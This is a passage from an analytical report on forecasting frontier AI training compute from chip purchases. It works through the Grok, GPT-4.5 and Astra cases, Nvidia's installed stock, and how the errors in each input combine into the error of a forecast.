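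Another option is to exchange the changes less often, say once every hundred steps. This needs a hundredth of the bandwidth, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, which may make the model worse for the same number of FLOP.

RL is easier to spread across sites than pre-training. A distant site can generate attempts with its own copy of the model, send back the text and scores, and receive updated parameters from time to time. Generating synthetic data requires even less communication between sites. As RL and synthetic data generation grow, the developer's total fleet becomes a better guide to what it can do, though its largest site remains the better guide to pre-training.

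Dean thought the links between OpenAI's data centres limited its pre-training in 2024. He estimated that OpenAI had one cluster of about 100,000 H100s, rented the rest from at least three providers, and probably couldn't connect the sites well enough for a larger run. This was a guess, but it fits what is known about Astra. The campus in Abilene, Texas had about 250,000 H100e installed in September 2025, almost exactly what 100,000 GB200s supply. The size of OpenAI's largest site would have been a much better predictor of Astra's pre-training than OpenAI's total fleet, which was at least seven times larger.

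The next run may follow the same pattern. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI plans to have 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. Infobae calculates that they could fill the entire Texas complex and need about 1.2 GW, including cooling. If they are GB200s, they would supply about 1 million H100e. That is an upper limit for a run at the site, since OpenAI could use some of the chips for other work. Neither report gives a date.

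Epoch AI expects that developers may spread training over more clusters once runs can't get longer. This would be harder for Anthropic than for OpenAI because Anthropic's fleet combines Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, which run at different speeds and need different software. Anthropic's largest known site, Amazon's campus in Indiana, had about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 at the end of 2025. If Anthropic kept its pre-training at one site with one type of chip, *s* couldn't exceed about 40% of its fleet, even if it stopped serving users and running experiments there.

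## How purchases and training compute have moved together so far

Each step in estimating training compute from a vendor's accounts adds uncertainty, so a forecaster should check whether chip purchases and training compute have grown together. Both have grown very fast, but at different rates, and the record is too short to show reliably that one leads the other.

### Two growth rates

The longest public series on installed chips covers only Nvidia. Epoch AI built it from Nvidia's revenue, assuming chips start running three months after their sale and last five years on average. Epoch found growth of about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

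| Fourth quarter of | Installed Nvidia chips, FLOP/s | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.4 × 10^19 | – |
| 2020 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 2.5-fold |
| 2021 | 3.3 × 10^20 | 2.4-fold |
| 2022 | 8.5 × 10^20 | 2.6-fold |
| 2023 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.7-fold |
| 2024 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 2.7-fold |

Growth then sped up a little, and the world's stock of all AI chips roughly tripled in 2025.

Frontier training compute has grown faster than Nvidia's installed computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute at fivefold a year since 2020, which means doubling every 5.2 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave a looser range of four- to fivefold a year. Nvidia's installed computing power grew about 70-fold between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024. Over the same period, training compute would have grown 1,000-fold at the lower rate and 3,000-fold at the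 higher one.

Training compute can outgrow the stock of chips partly because runs have become longer. By Epoch AI's estimate, their duration grew 1.4-fold a year. The peak 16-bit rate of AI hardware grew 36% a year, according to Epoch AI. Dividing the growth of training compute by both leaves the part due to more chips per run:

| Source of growth | Training compute grows fivefold a year | Training compute grows fourfold a year |
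|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Faster chips | 1.36-fold | 1.36-fold |
| More chips per run, and everything else | 2.6-fold | 2.1-fold |

"Everything else" includes better utilisation and the switch to 8-bit arithmetic. The factors multiply, so their shares of the total must be calculated using logarithms. More chips account for 54 to 60% of the growth, longer runs for 21 to 24%, and faster chips for about a fifth. The breakdown that IAPS cites attributes 40% to more chips and a third to longer runs. The two breakdowns probably differ because they cover different periods. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth to longer runs when it counts from 2018.

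A 'stock' of AI chips measured in FLOP/s already reflects both the number of chips and their speed, so neither can explain why training compute grows faster than the stock. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the stock 2.3-fold, the difference is a factor of 2.2 a year. Longer runs explain a factor of 1.4. The remaining factor of 1.55 has to come mainly from the largest run using a growing share of the world's chips. Over five years, this would multiply that share by nine. If training compute grows only fourfold a year, the remaining factor is 1.24 and the share triples over five years.

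According to Epoch AI, the cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, while hyperscalers' capital spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year. The growth rate of chip purchases has therefore been a poor guide to the growth rate of training compute. Purchases could still help predict when training compute will jump, if unusually large chip deliveries come before unusually large runs.

### Colossus and the Grok models

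xAI is the best single case, because for most of 2024 and 2025 it trained its own models on its own cluster. The table compares Epoch AI's dates for Colossus 1 with the releases of Grok 3 and Grok 4.

| | Grok 3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster size before the run | 100,000 H100e | 200,000 H100e |
| Date the cluster reached that size | 2 September 2024 | 17 February 2025 |
| Model released | 17 February 2025 | 9 July 2025 |
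| Time between | 5.5 months | 4.7 months |
| Training compute | about 3 × 10^26 FLOP | about 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

The Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI. The Grok 3 figure is a rough calculation of 2.7 to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which assumes that 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 120 days at 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. So a doubling of chips was followed within five months by a model that took 1.4 to 1.9 times as much compute.

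The delivery dates are less certain, because Epoch AI mostly dates xAI's chips by when they started running. If installation took the usual one to two quarters after the sale, Nvidia sold the first 100,000 between March and June 2024. It sold about 1.2 million H100s and H200s in the first half of that year, so xAI would have taken about 8% of them. Grok 3's release would then have come 8 to 12 months after the sale, towards the short end of the 9 to 18 months estimated earlier.

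The date for the second 100,000 chips may also be too late. It coincides with the launch of Grok 3, so it could be when xAI announced the larger cluster rather than when the chips started running. If so, some of them may have helped train Grok 3, and the gap between the expansion and Grok 4 was longer than the table shows.

Training Grok 4 would have fit within the 142 days between the Grok 3 and Grok 4 releases under two different assumptions. Training it from scratch at 35% utilisation would have taken 200,000 H100s about 84 days. If xAI instead reused Grok 3's pre-training and added 2 × 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the job would have taken about 117 days.

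The agreement between purchases and training compute is weaker evidence than it looks, because outsiders often estimate a closed model's training compute from the size of its cluster and the length of the run. The Grok 3 figure above comes entirely from such a calculation, so it isn't independent evidence that more chips led to more training compute. The release dates are better evidence because they don't depend on the chip counts.

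The case also becomes much less clear after Grok 4. The Colossus sites grew to about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, seven times the size of the cluster behind Grok 4. A forecaster who scaled up Grok 4's training compute in proportion would have expected a run of 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP to be possible by then. Yet in July 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. xAI may have trained a larger model whose compute outsiders couldn't estimate, or it may not have tried to train one. By then it was also renting much of its capacity to Anthropic.

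### What followed the 2023 sales jump

Nvidia's sales provide a test that doesn't depend on one company's plans. According to Epoch AI's table of Nvidia's results, its data-centre revenue was between $3.6 billion and $3.9 billion in each of the four quarters to January 2023. It rose to $4.3 billion in the next quarter, $10.3 billion in the quarter to July 2023, and $18.4 billion in the quarter to January 2024.

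The increase in computing power was slightly larger, at 5.8-fold. In Epoch AI's January 2026 data, Nvidia sold 77,000 H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 450,000 in the last quarter of 2023. If purchases lead training compute, unusually large training runs should follow some time later.

The table compares the training compute of four later models with projections that assume fivefold annual growth from GPT-4. Extrapolating the hundredfold increases between earlier GPT models gives about 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023.

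| Model | Released | Estimated training compute, FLOP | Fivefold growth from GPT-4, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | at least 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^26 |

(For Llama 3.1, Meta's largest model of 2024, the estimate uses a record of 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, which Epoch AI used to work out how often GPUs fail. It assumes 40% utilisation. Meta may have trained for longer.)

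Meta was already using H100s to train Llama 3.1, but only a small fraction of those Nvidia had sold. The first models trained with more than 20 times GPT-4's compute appeared in February 2025, about 20 months after the middle of the quarter in which Nvidia's revenue jumped. The training runs began earlier. GPT-4.5 probably started training in May 2024, and Epoch AI dates the first sites with the equivalent of 80,000 to 100,000 H100s to August and September 2024. These dates are 11 to 15 months after the jump.

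Total supply doesn't explain all of this delay. By the end of 2023, Nvidia had sold about a million Hopper chips, so a cluster of 100,000 would have needed only a tenth of them. But Nvidia had sold most of them in the second half of the year, and many weren't yet running. The installed stock grew only 1.7-fold in 2023 and 2.7-fold in 2024, so the jump in sales appeared in the stock about a year late. Buyers also wanted chips for inference after ChatGPT became popular, and no developer had yet put 100,000 H100s in one place.

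Training compute does seem to have jumped after purchases did. The jump brought the largest runs back to the old trend or slightly above it, rather than well above it. Even this depends on the estimate of GPT-4's training compute. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, all the trend values in the table double and all four models fall below them.

A simpler possible explanation is that developers would have increased their training runs at about this rate whatever happened to Nvidia's sales in 2023, since they used such a small part of the chips. A single jump isn't enough to rule this out.

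### Why the two series correlate at any lag

A forecaster could plot the two series together, find a correlation close to 1, and conclude that purchases predict training compute. The correlation would be real but nearly useless. Suppose training compute *C* and the stock of chips *S* both grow at constant rates *b* and *d*:

ln C(t) = a + b × t

ln S(t) = c + d × t

Then for any lag *L*:

ln C(t) = constant + (b ÷ d) × ln S(t − L)

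The fit is perfect whether *L* is one month or five years, because a different lag only changes the constant. With fivefold growth in training compute and 2.3-fold growth in the stock, *b ÷ d* is about 1.9, so training compute would appear to rise almost with the square of the stock. Any other quantity that grew steadily over the same years would fit just as well, so the fit does not establish a law, though the forecaster might think it does.

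Epoch AI found the same property when it tested its assumption about the delay between sale and use. With delays of one, three and six months, the stock grew 2.3- to 2.4-fold a year in each case. The growth rate is therefore a robust estimate, but it contains almost no information about the delay.

Nvidia's quarterly H100e sales grew at a nearly constant rate from the second quarter of 2022 to the end of 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of sales explains 97% of the variation and implies growth of 3.2-fold a year, close to the 3.3-fold (90% interval: 2.7 to 4.1) that Epoch AI found for all the chip designers it tracks. Only the remaining 3% of the variation can provide information about timing.

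| Quarters | Nvidia's sales compared with the line |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2022 and first of 2023 | 29 to 37% below |
| Third quarter of 2023 to first of 2024 | 22 to 32% above |
| Third and fourth quarters of 2025 | 12 to 19% below |

Sales relative to the line varied by a factor of about two between the lowest and highest points, which is less than the uncertainty about one training run. For GPT-4.5, multiplying the high estimates for number of chips and duration gives 4.6 times the result of multiplying the low estimates. Errors this large could hide even a strong effect of purchases on training compute.

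The number of runs is also small. Epoch AI's study of training duration covered 38 models over about five years, and a test of the largest runs would use only a few from each year.

Purchases also respond to what buyers expect. The 2023 jump in purchases followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Excitement about those models also brought developers the money for larger runs, which would make purchases and training compute rise together even if neither affected the other. xAI presumably planned to train a larger model and then bought the chips to do it.

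A chip order placed for a planned training run can still be useful to a forecaster, because it is an early sign of that run whatever caused the order. But if the reason for buying changes and most new chips are for inference, a surge in purchases is weaker evidence of upcoming training runs than it was when developers bought chips mainly for training.

### A fairer test

A useful test would remove the trend from both series and compare what is left. Let *x* be the gap between the logarithm of purchases and its trend, and *y* the same gap for the largest training runs. The test would then fit:

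y(t) = β × x(t − L) + γ × y(t − 1) + error

The *γ* term is included because an unusually large run often follows another one. Purchases would count as a leading indicator if *β* were clearly positive and if, for models not used to fit the equation, forecasts that included *x* had smaller errors than forecasts from the trend alone.

The tester should choose the lag *L* in advance. Three to six quarters would be reasonable, given the delays between purchase and release. Trying every lag from zero to six quarters and reporting the best would give about a 30% chance of a "significant" result at the 5% level by luck, if the seven tests were independent.

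Fifteen quarters of sales data give only nine pairs at a lag of six quarters. A correlation across nine pairs has to exceed 0.67 to be significant, and neighbouring quarters are too similar to count as separate evidence. The data effectively contain only one large dip and one large surge, both from before the middle of 2024.

The test should also use only figures that were public at the time, which is difficult. Epoch AI's current table lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in the rows for 2024, though Anthropic didn't rent the site until 2026. A tester relying on the table would attribute the chips that trained Grok 3 to Anthropic. Epoch AI's revised chip counts pose a similar but milder problem, because it has adjusted some of them to match later disclosures.

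Comparing developers with one another would be more informative than looking only at the world total. All of them face the same general boom, so differences between them can't come from a shared trend. Epoch AI's user estimates imply the following growth during 2025:

- Anthropic, 5.7-fold
- OpenAI, 4.5-fold
- Meta Superintelligence Labs, 4.0-fold
- Google DeepMind, 3.8-fold
- SpaceXAI, 3.1-fold

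If access to chips predicts training compute, Anthropic's largest run should have grown the most by late 2026 and SpaceXAI's the least. One year of data on five developers wouldn't settle whether it does, but repeating the comparison each year would add evidence faster than waiting for another boom. OpenAI's smaller run for GPT-5 would count against the idea, because the company's chip fleet was growing quickly at the time.

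It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test. Epoch AI's analysis of chip sales fits a growth trend over time but doesn't compare it with training runs.

### How AI 2027's forecast of the chip stock turned out

Forecasting training compute from purchases also requires forecasting the purchases. The clearest purchase forecast to check is the one Dean wrote in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He multiplied expected growth in chip efficiency (1.35-fold a year) by expected growth in chip production (1.65-fold a year), which he thought packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit.

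| End of | Dean, April 2025 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 million H100e | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 50 million (extrapolated) |

The later figures for 2023 and 2024 are sums of the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's January 2026 data. They leave out all chips sold before 2022 and Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips sold before 2024. The 2025 figure is Epoch AI's, and the 2026 figure assumes 2.5-fold growth.

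Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was only 10% too low because two errors partly cancelled. He overestimated the starting stock of chips, but expected it to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, when it grew about 2.9-fold. If he had applied his growth rate to a starting stock of 6.9 million, he would have forecast 14.6 million, more than a quarter below the later estimate.

Most of the excess came from older chips and from companies other than Nvidia. For 2023, Dean estimated that Nvidia had shipped 1.2 million H100e, close to the later figure of 1.1 million. He added 0.8 million for the rest of the market, mostly Google, but the later data include only 0.2 million from Google. His estimate of 5 million for all chips made in 2024 was also close to the later figure of 5.3 million.

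Forecasters have to check their predictions against incomplete sales data. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e, but that total left out most of the last quarter's sales. Anyone who treated it as the year-end figure would have thought Dean's forecast was up to 20% too high, when it was too low.

He was less accurate about individual companies. He expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025, but its two Colossus sites had only about 550,000 running at the end of the year. His figures imply 2.7 million for Meta at the end of 2025, compared with a later estimate of 2.3 million, and about 4 million for Google, compared with 5 million. These errors can cancel in the world total, but they matter a great deal when forecasting one developer's next model.

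The detailed model may not have added much either. Multiplying Dean's 8.5 million by the 2.3-fold growth of Nvidia's installed chips would have given 19.6 million for the end of 2025, which is slightly more accurate than his own forecast.

### Why 2026 models can't settle the question yet

The best current test would be whether the huge purchases of 2025 led to much larger training runs in 2026, but public estimates aren't good enough to tell. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. More recent reports about GPT-6 Astra give the number of chips but not the total training compute.

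GPT-6 Astra shows how much is missing. OpenAI released it almost 14 months after xAI released Grok 4. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, different growth rates predict the following for the largest run at that date:

| Annual growth | Expected training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Fivefold, the long-run trend | 3.2 × 10^27 |
| Fourfold | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 2.5-fold, like recent chip sales | 1.4 × 10^27 |

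The earlier estimate for Astra's pre-training, 7 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP, is below all three, but it assumes 16-bit arithmetic. If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the estimate would double, to as much as 1.8 × 10^27. If reinforcement learning then took as much compute as pre-training, the total could reach 3.6 × 10^27, which is above the long-run trend. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which arithmetic it used or how much compute went to reinforcement learning, so the estimates allow for either a sharp slowdown or none.

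At the low end, the largest known run's share of the world's chips would have shrunk. Grok 3 used 100,000 H100s, about 2% of the chips running worldwide in late 2024, allowing one quarter between sale and use. Astra's 253,000 H100e were little more than 1% of those running in spring 2026. For several years before that, the share had to grow for training compute to keep increasing fivefold.

Epoch AI still reported fivefold growth in November 2026, but there are so few recent estimates that the figure probably depends mostly on older models and could miss a slowdown that has already begun. For now, a test using published totals has to stop with Grok 4 in July 2025, so it misses almost all the models trained on chips bought in 2025. Those chips made up about two thirds of all the AI computing power ever sold by the end of that year.

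## A worked forecast and its combined error

A forecaster can see how uncertain the result is by working through every step of the forecast for one quarter's purchases. This example follows the chips sold in the fourth quarter of 2025 to OpenAI, and several of its inputs are assumptions.

### From one quarter's sales to OpenAI's fleet

Vendors sold about 4 million H100e in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's rounded totals. Voronoi's *Ranked* lists 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia in that quarter, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei, for a total of 4.5 million. Using the higher total would raise this step's results by 13%.

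With a lag of one quarter, the chips would have started running between January and March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025. If OpenAI received the same share of these new chips, it would have gained 400,000 to 600,000 H100e.

OpenAI seems to have taken a similar share of new chips in 2025, when it added about 1.36 million H100e. If the world's running stock tripled to 16 million that year, 10.7 million H100e started running, and OpenAI took 13% of them. Dean expected shares of 15 to 20% for the largest two or three developers. At 20%, OpenAI would have gained 800,000 H100e from the quarter.

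Adding 500,000 H100e, the middle of the 10 to 15% range, would have raised OpenAI's fleet from 1.74 million to 2.24 million by the end of March 2026. That is close to the 2.3 million it would have had if it were growing at a constant percentage rate towards the 5.2 million expected at the end of the year. Both figures start from 1.74 million, so their agreement supports the estimate of growth but not the starting figure.

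A developer's whole fleet is a better starting point than one quarter's chips, because the developer has no reason to reserve those chips for a single run and leave its older ones out. If OpenAI did put all 500,000 of the quarter's chips into one run for 100 days at 35% utilisation, the run would use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the compute of Grok 4.

### What the whole fleet could do

With OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, the H100's 16-bit peak rate and the same utilisation and duration, the training-compute formula gives:

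(1.74 × 10^6) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.35 × (8.64 × 10^6) = 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP

This is an upper limit, because to reach it OpenAI would have had to stop serving about a billion users, halt every experiment and use all its sites to train one model.

The ceiling also depends on the assumed arithmetic precision and fleet size. Training in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would double it to about 10^28. If OpenAI added new chips as they arrived, its fleet would have been about 17% larger on average over the 100 days.

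A run confined to one site has a much lower limit. The campus in Abilene, Texas had about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, according to Epoch AI. The whole campus could perform 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, or 29% of the ceiling.

The forecast falls in proportion to the share of the fleet that works on the run.

| Share of the fleet | Training compute, FLOP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.2 × 10^27 | The ceiling |
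| 50% | 2.6 × 10^27 | All of OpenAI's R&D compute, at its 2025 share |
| 30% | 1.6 × 10^27 | Top of the 20 to 30% estimated for GPT-4.5 |
| 15% | 7.8 × 10^26 | Top of the range for GPT-6 Astra's pre-training |
| 8% | 4.2 × 10^26 | Bottom of the range for Astra's pre-training |

Other developers have used very different shares of their compute for a single training run. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, on 32,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. That was about 13% of the compute its AI lab had at the end of 2024. xAI probably used around three quarters of its compute for Grok 3, if it trained the model on the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 and had the equivalent of about 34,000 H100s elsewhere.

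The central forecast for the final run is 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming that OpenAI uses half of its compute for R&D and that the run takes 30% of that half, or 15% of the fleet, while it lasts. This is close to the earlier estimate for Astra's pre-training, but it doesn't count as a successful prediction, because the 30% was chosen with Astra's size already known.

### Combining the errors

Each input has its own uncertainty, which is easiest to express as a factor *r*: the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by *r* and the estimate multiplied by *r*. OpenAI's 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e corresponds to a factor of 1.32, the square root of the top divided by the bottom. (The interval is slightly lopsided, with more room below the median than above it.)

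If the errors are independent, the combined factor is:

r = exp(√[(ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + … + (ln rₙ)²])

The forecast is a product of its inputs, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, which is why the formula squares the logarithms before summing them. The formula is exact if each input has a log-normal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve.

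Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind is a good check on the formula because it multiplies three uncertain numbers. The published intervals for these numbers correspond to factors of 1.17 for the chips Google owns, 1.26 for the part that is running and 1.45 for DeepMind's share. The formula combines these into 1.59, the same factor that corresponds to Epoch's Monte Carlo interval for DeepMind, which comes from thousands of random draws.

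The table applies the formula to the OpenAI forecast. Only the first factor comes from a published interval. The others are illustrative.

| Input | Central value | Factor | Range | Part of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet size | 1.74 million H100e | 1.32 | 1.3–2.3 million | 5% |
| R&D share of compute | 50% | 1.2 | 42–60% | 2% |
| Final run's share of R&D compute | 30% | 3 | 10–90% | 76% |
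| Utilisation | 35% | 1.4 | 25–49% | 7% |
| Duration | 100 days | 1.5 | 67–150 days | 10% |

The combined factor is 3.5, so the forecast ranges from 2.2 × 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP, or from about the training compute of GPT-4.5 to more than five times that of Grok 4. Multiplying the five factors together would give 10 instead of 3.5, but that assumes every input is wrong in the same direction.

If OpenAI published the exact size of its fleet, the combined factor would fall only from 3.5 to 3.4. Better purchase data can't reduce it further, since they could at most reveal the fleet's size. DeepMind's fleet is less certain, so knowing its exact size would reduce the combined factor slightly more, from 3.7 to 3.4, with the other factors unchanged.

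An unexpected change in purchases has a similarly small effect on the forecast. If vendors had sold 20% more chips than expected in the fourth quarter of 2025 and OpenAI had received its usual share, its fleet in March would have been 100,000 H100e larger, but the forecast for its next run would have risen by less than 5%.

### Changing the assumptions

The factor of 3 for the final run's share matters most, and it is a judgement based on a handful of runs. The next table varies this factor and keeps the other four the same.

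| Factor for the final run's share | Combined factor | Combined factor if the fleet is known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (known exactly) | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

Knowing the final run's share of R&D compute would cut the combined error factor almost in half, while knowing the fleet size would cut it by at most about a tenth. An error factor of 5 on the share makes sense only if the central estimate is 20% or less, because a run can't use more than 100% of R&D compute. Even with a factor of 3, about 4% of random draws would exceed that limit, so a full Monte Carlo model would have to cut them off at 100%.

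The factor for the R&D share is probably the most optimistic of the smaller ones. OpenAI's share fell from 74% to about half in one year, so a forecaster without recent spending figures might need a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.2, which would raise the combined factor to 3.7. The range for utilisation may also be too high for a run with a lot of reinforcement learning, where utilisation could average less than 25%.

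The errors may not be independent either. A developer in a hurry might use more chips for less time, in which case a high share would tend to go with a short run and the two errors would partly cancel. For two inputs with correlation *ρ*, the sum under the square root gains an extra term:

2ρ × ln r₁ × ln r₂

A correlation of −0.5 between the final run's share and its duration lowers the combined factor from 3.5 to 2.9. A correlation of +0.5, which would fit a developer that makes its most important runs both larger and longer, raises it to 4.2.

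A forecaster who knows a developer's yearly spending does not need to estimate how long a training run lasts. If a run uses a tenth of the year's chip time, it performs the same number of FLOP whether it uses 40% of the chips for three months or 20% for six, as long as utilisation is the same. Leaving out the duration estimate lowers the combined error to a factor of 3.3.

### Errors in level and errors in trend

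Errors in level shift every estimate by the same proportion, so they cancel when a forecaster calculates growth. If analysts assume a chip price that is 10% too high in each of two years, they undercount the chips by about 9% in both years but still calculate the growth correctly.

The same would be true of OpenAI's fleet if its power figures include cooling and other losses. The fleet would still have grown about 4.5-fold in 2025, provided the losses took the same share of the power each year.

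An error that changes over time distorts the trend, and a new generation of chips is the most likely cause. Using its model, Epoch AI counted 8% more Hoppers and 15% fewer Blackwells through October 2025 than Nvidia's chief executive disclosed. The table applies those errors to a simplified market that grows 2.5-fold each year and switches completely from Hopper to Blackwell after the first year.

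| Year | Chips sold | True sales, H100e | Estimated sales, H100e | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hopper | 2.0 million | 2.15 million | – |
| 2 | Blackwell | 5.0 million | 4.23 million | 2.0-fold |
| 3 | Blackwell | 12.5 million | 10.6 million | 2.5-fold |

The estimates show a slowdown in the second year and then a recovery, neither of which happened. In the third year, the estimated level is still 15% too low, but the growth rate is correct. Nvidia's real changeover took several quarters, which would have spread out the distortion and made it harder to notice.

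The same problem could return with Vera Rubin. Analysts' price estimates for a Rubin rack differ by more than half, so an apparent change in growth between late 2026 and early 2027 might come from using the wrong price. A forecaster could check this by calculating growth at both the low and high ends of the Rubin price range. If the turning point appears at only one end, it isn't good evidence of a real change in growth.

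These errors shrink when growth is averaged over longer periods. From the first year in the table to the second, estimated sales grow 2.0-fold instead of 2.5-fold. If the market then stayed with Blackwell for two more years, estimated growth over all three years would average 2.3-fold a year.

Random errors shrink in the same way over longer periods. Suppose each quarter's estimate is uncertain by a factor of 1.1, independently of the others. The ratio between any two quarters is then uncertain by a factor of 1.14. Between neighbouring quarters, true growth of 1.26-fold could appear as 1.10-fold to 1.44-fold. Over two years, the same error is spread across eight quarters, so true growth of 2.5-fold a year would appear as 2.3-fold to 2.7-fold.

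### Comparing two owners

Uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales affects every owner's estimate, but it matters much less when a forecaster compares two owners. If Nvidia sold *T* chips and two companies bought shares *a* and *b*, then:

(T × a) ÷ (T × b) = a ÷ b

The total cancels, so only errors in the shares affect the comparison.

In the earlier calculation for the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft acquired 520,000 H100e from Nvidia and Meta acquired 320,000. If, for illustration, Nvidia's total is uncertain by a factor of 1.3 and each company's share by a factor of 1.1, Microsoft's range is 393,000 to 687,000 and Meta's is 242,000 to 423,000. An error in Nvidia's total would change both estimates by the same factor, so only the errors in the two shares affect their ratio. Microsoft's purchases were 1.6 times Meta's, with a range of 1.4 to 1.9, so Microsoft probably bought more even though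 the two companies' ranges overlap. Treating those ranges as independent would have given a ratio of 1.1 to 2.4.

The shares aren't fully independent either, since analysts divide a fixed group total among the hyperscalers. If Microsoft's share is too high, another company's is probably too low. A correlation of −0.5 between the two shares would widen the range for the ratio slightly, but Microsoft would still be well ahead.

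This works best when both estimates come from the same source. The estimates for Microsoft's Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs share no total that would cancel, because the first starts from Nvidia's accounts and the second from Broadcom's.

OpenAI and Anthropic are in between. Their intervals for the end of 2025 overlap, and if the errors in the two estimates were independent, there would be about an 8% chance that Anthropic had more compute. But both estimates use much the same assumptions about Nvidia's sales to convert power into chips, so some of their errors should cancel in the comparison. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI raised about 50% more money than Anthropic in 2025, and considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more compute.

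### Which forecasts are most reliable

Ceilings are the most reliable forecasts, because they don't depend on how a developer divides its chips. A forecaster can also make a ceiling safer by choosing generous inputs. The fleet, utilisation and duration are together uncertain by a factor of 1.8, so generous values raise OpenAI's ceiling from 5.2 × 10^27 to 9.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Allowing for 8-bit training doubles this to about 2 × 10^28. A claim that OpenAI had trained a model with 10^29 FLOP in early 2026 would therefore have been very hard to believe, but such a high ceiling rules out little else.

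Growth over several quarters is the next most reliable estimate, because it requires only the vendors' total sales and constant errors cancel out. Growth from one quarter to the next is much less reliable, especially when a new chip is being introduced.

Comparisons between owners rank third because they also need each owner's share, which vendors don't publish. They are fairly reliable when two companies buy from the same vendor and their purchases differ widely. A comparison between Amazon's and Google's Nvidia purchases is close to a guess, because their estimated shares are the same and both are poorly known.

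Forecasts of a particular run are the least reliable. With a combined factor of 3.5, the top of the range is more than 12 times the bottom, and most of that width comes from a decision made inside the company. If the developer stated how many chips of which type it used for the run, that would replace the first three inputs and leave only utilisation and duration to estimate. The combined factor would fall to 1.7, which is lower than a forecaster could get from perfect purchase data.
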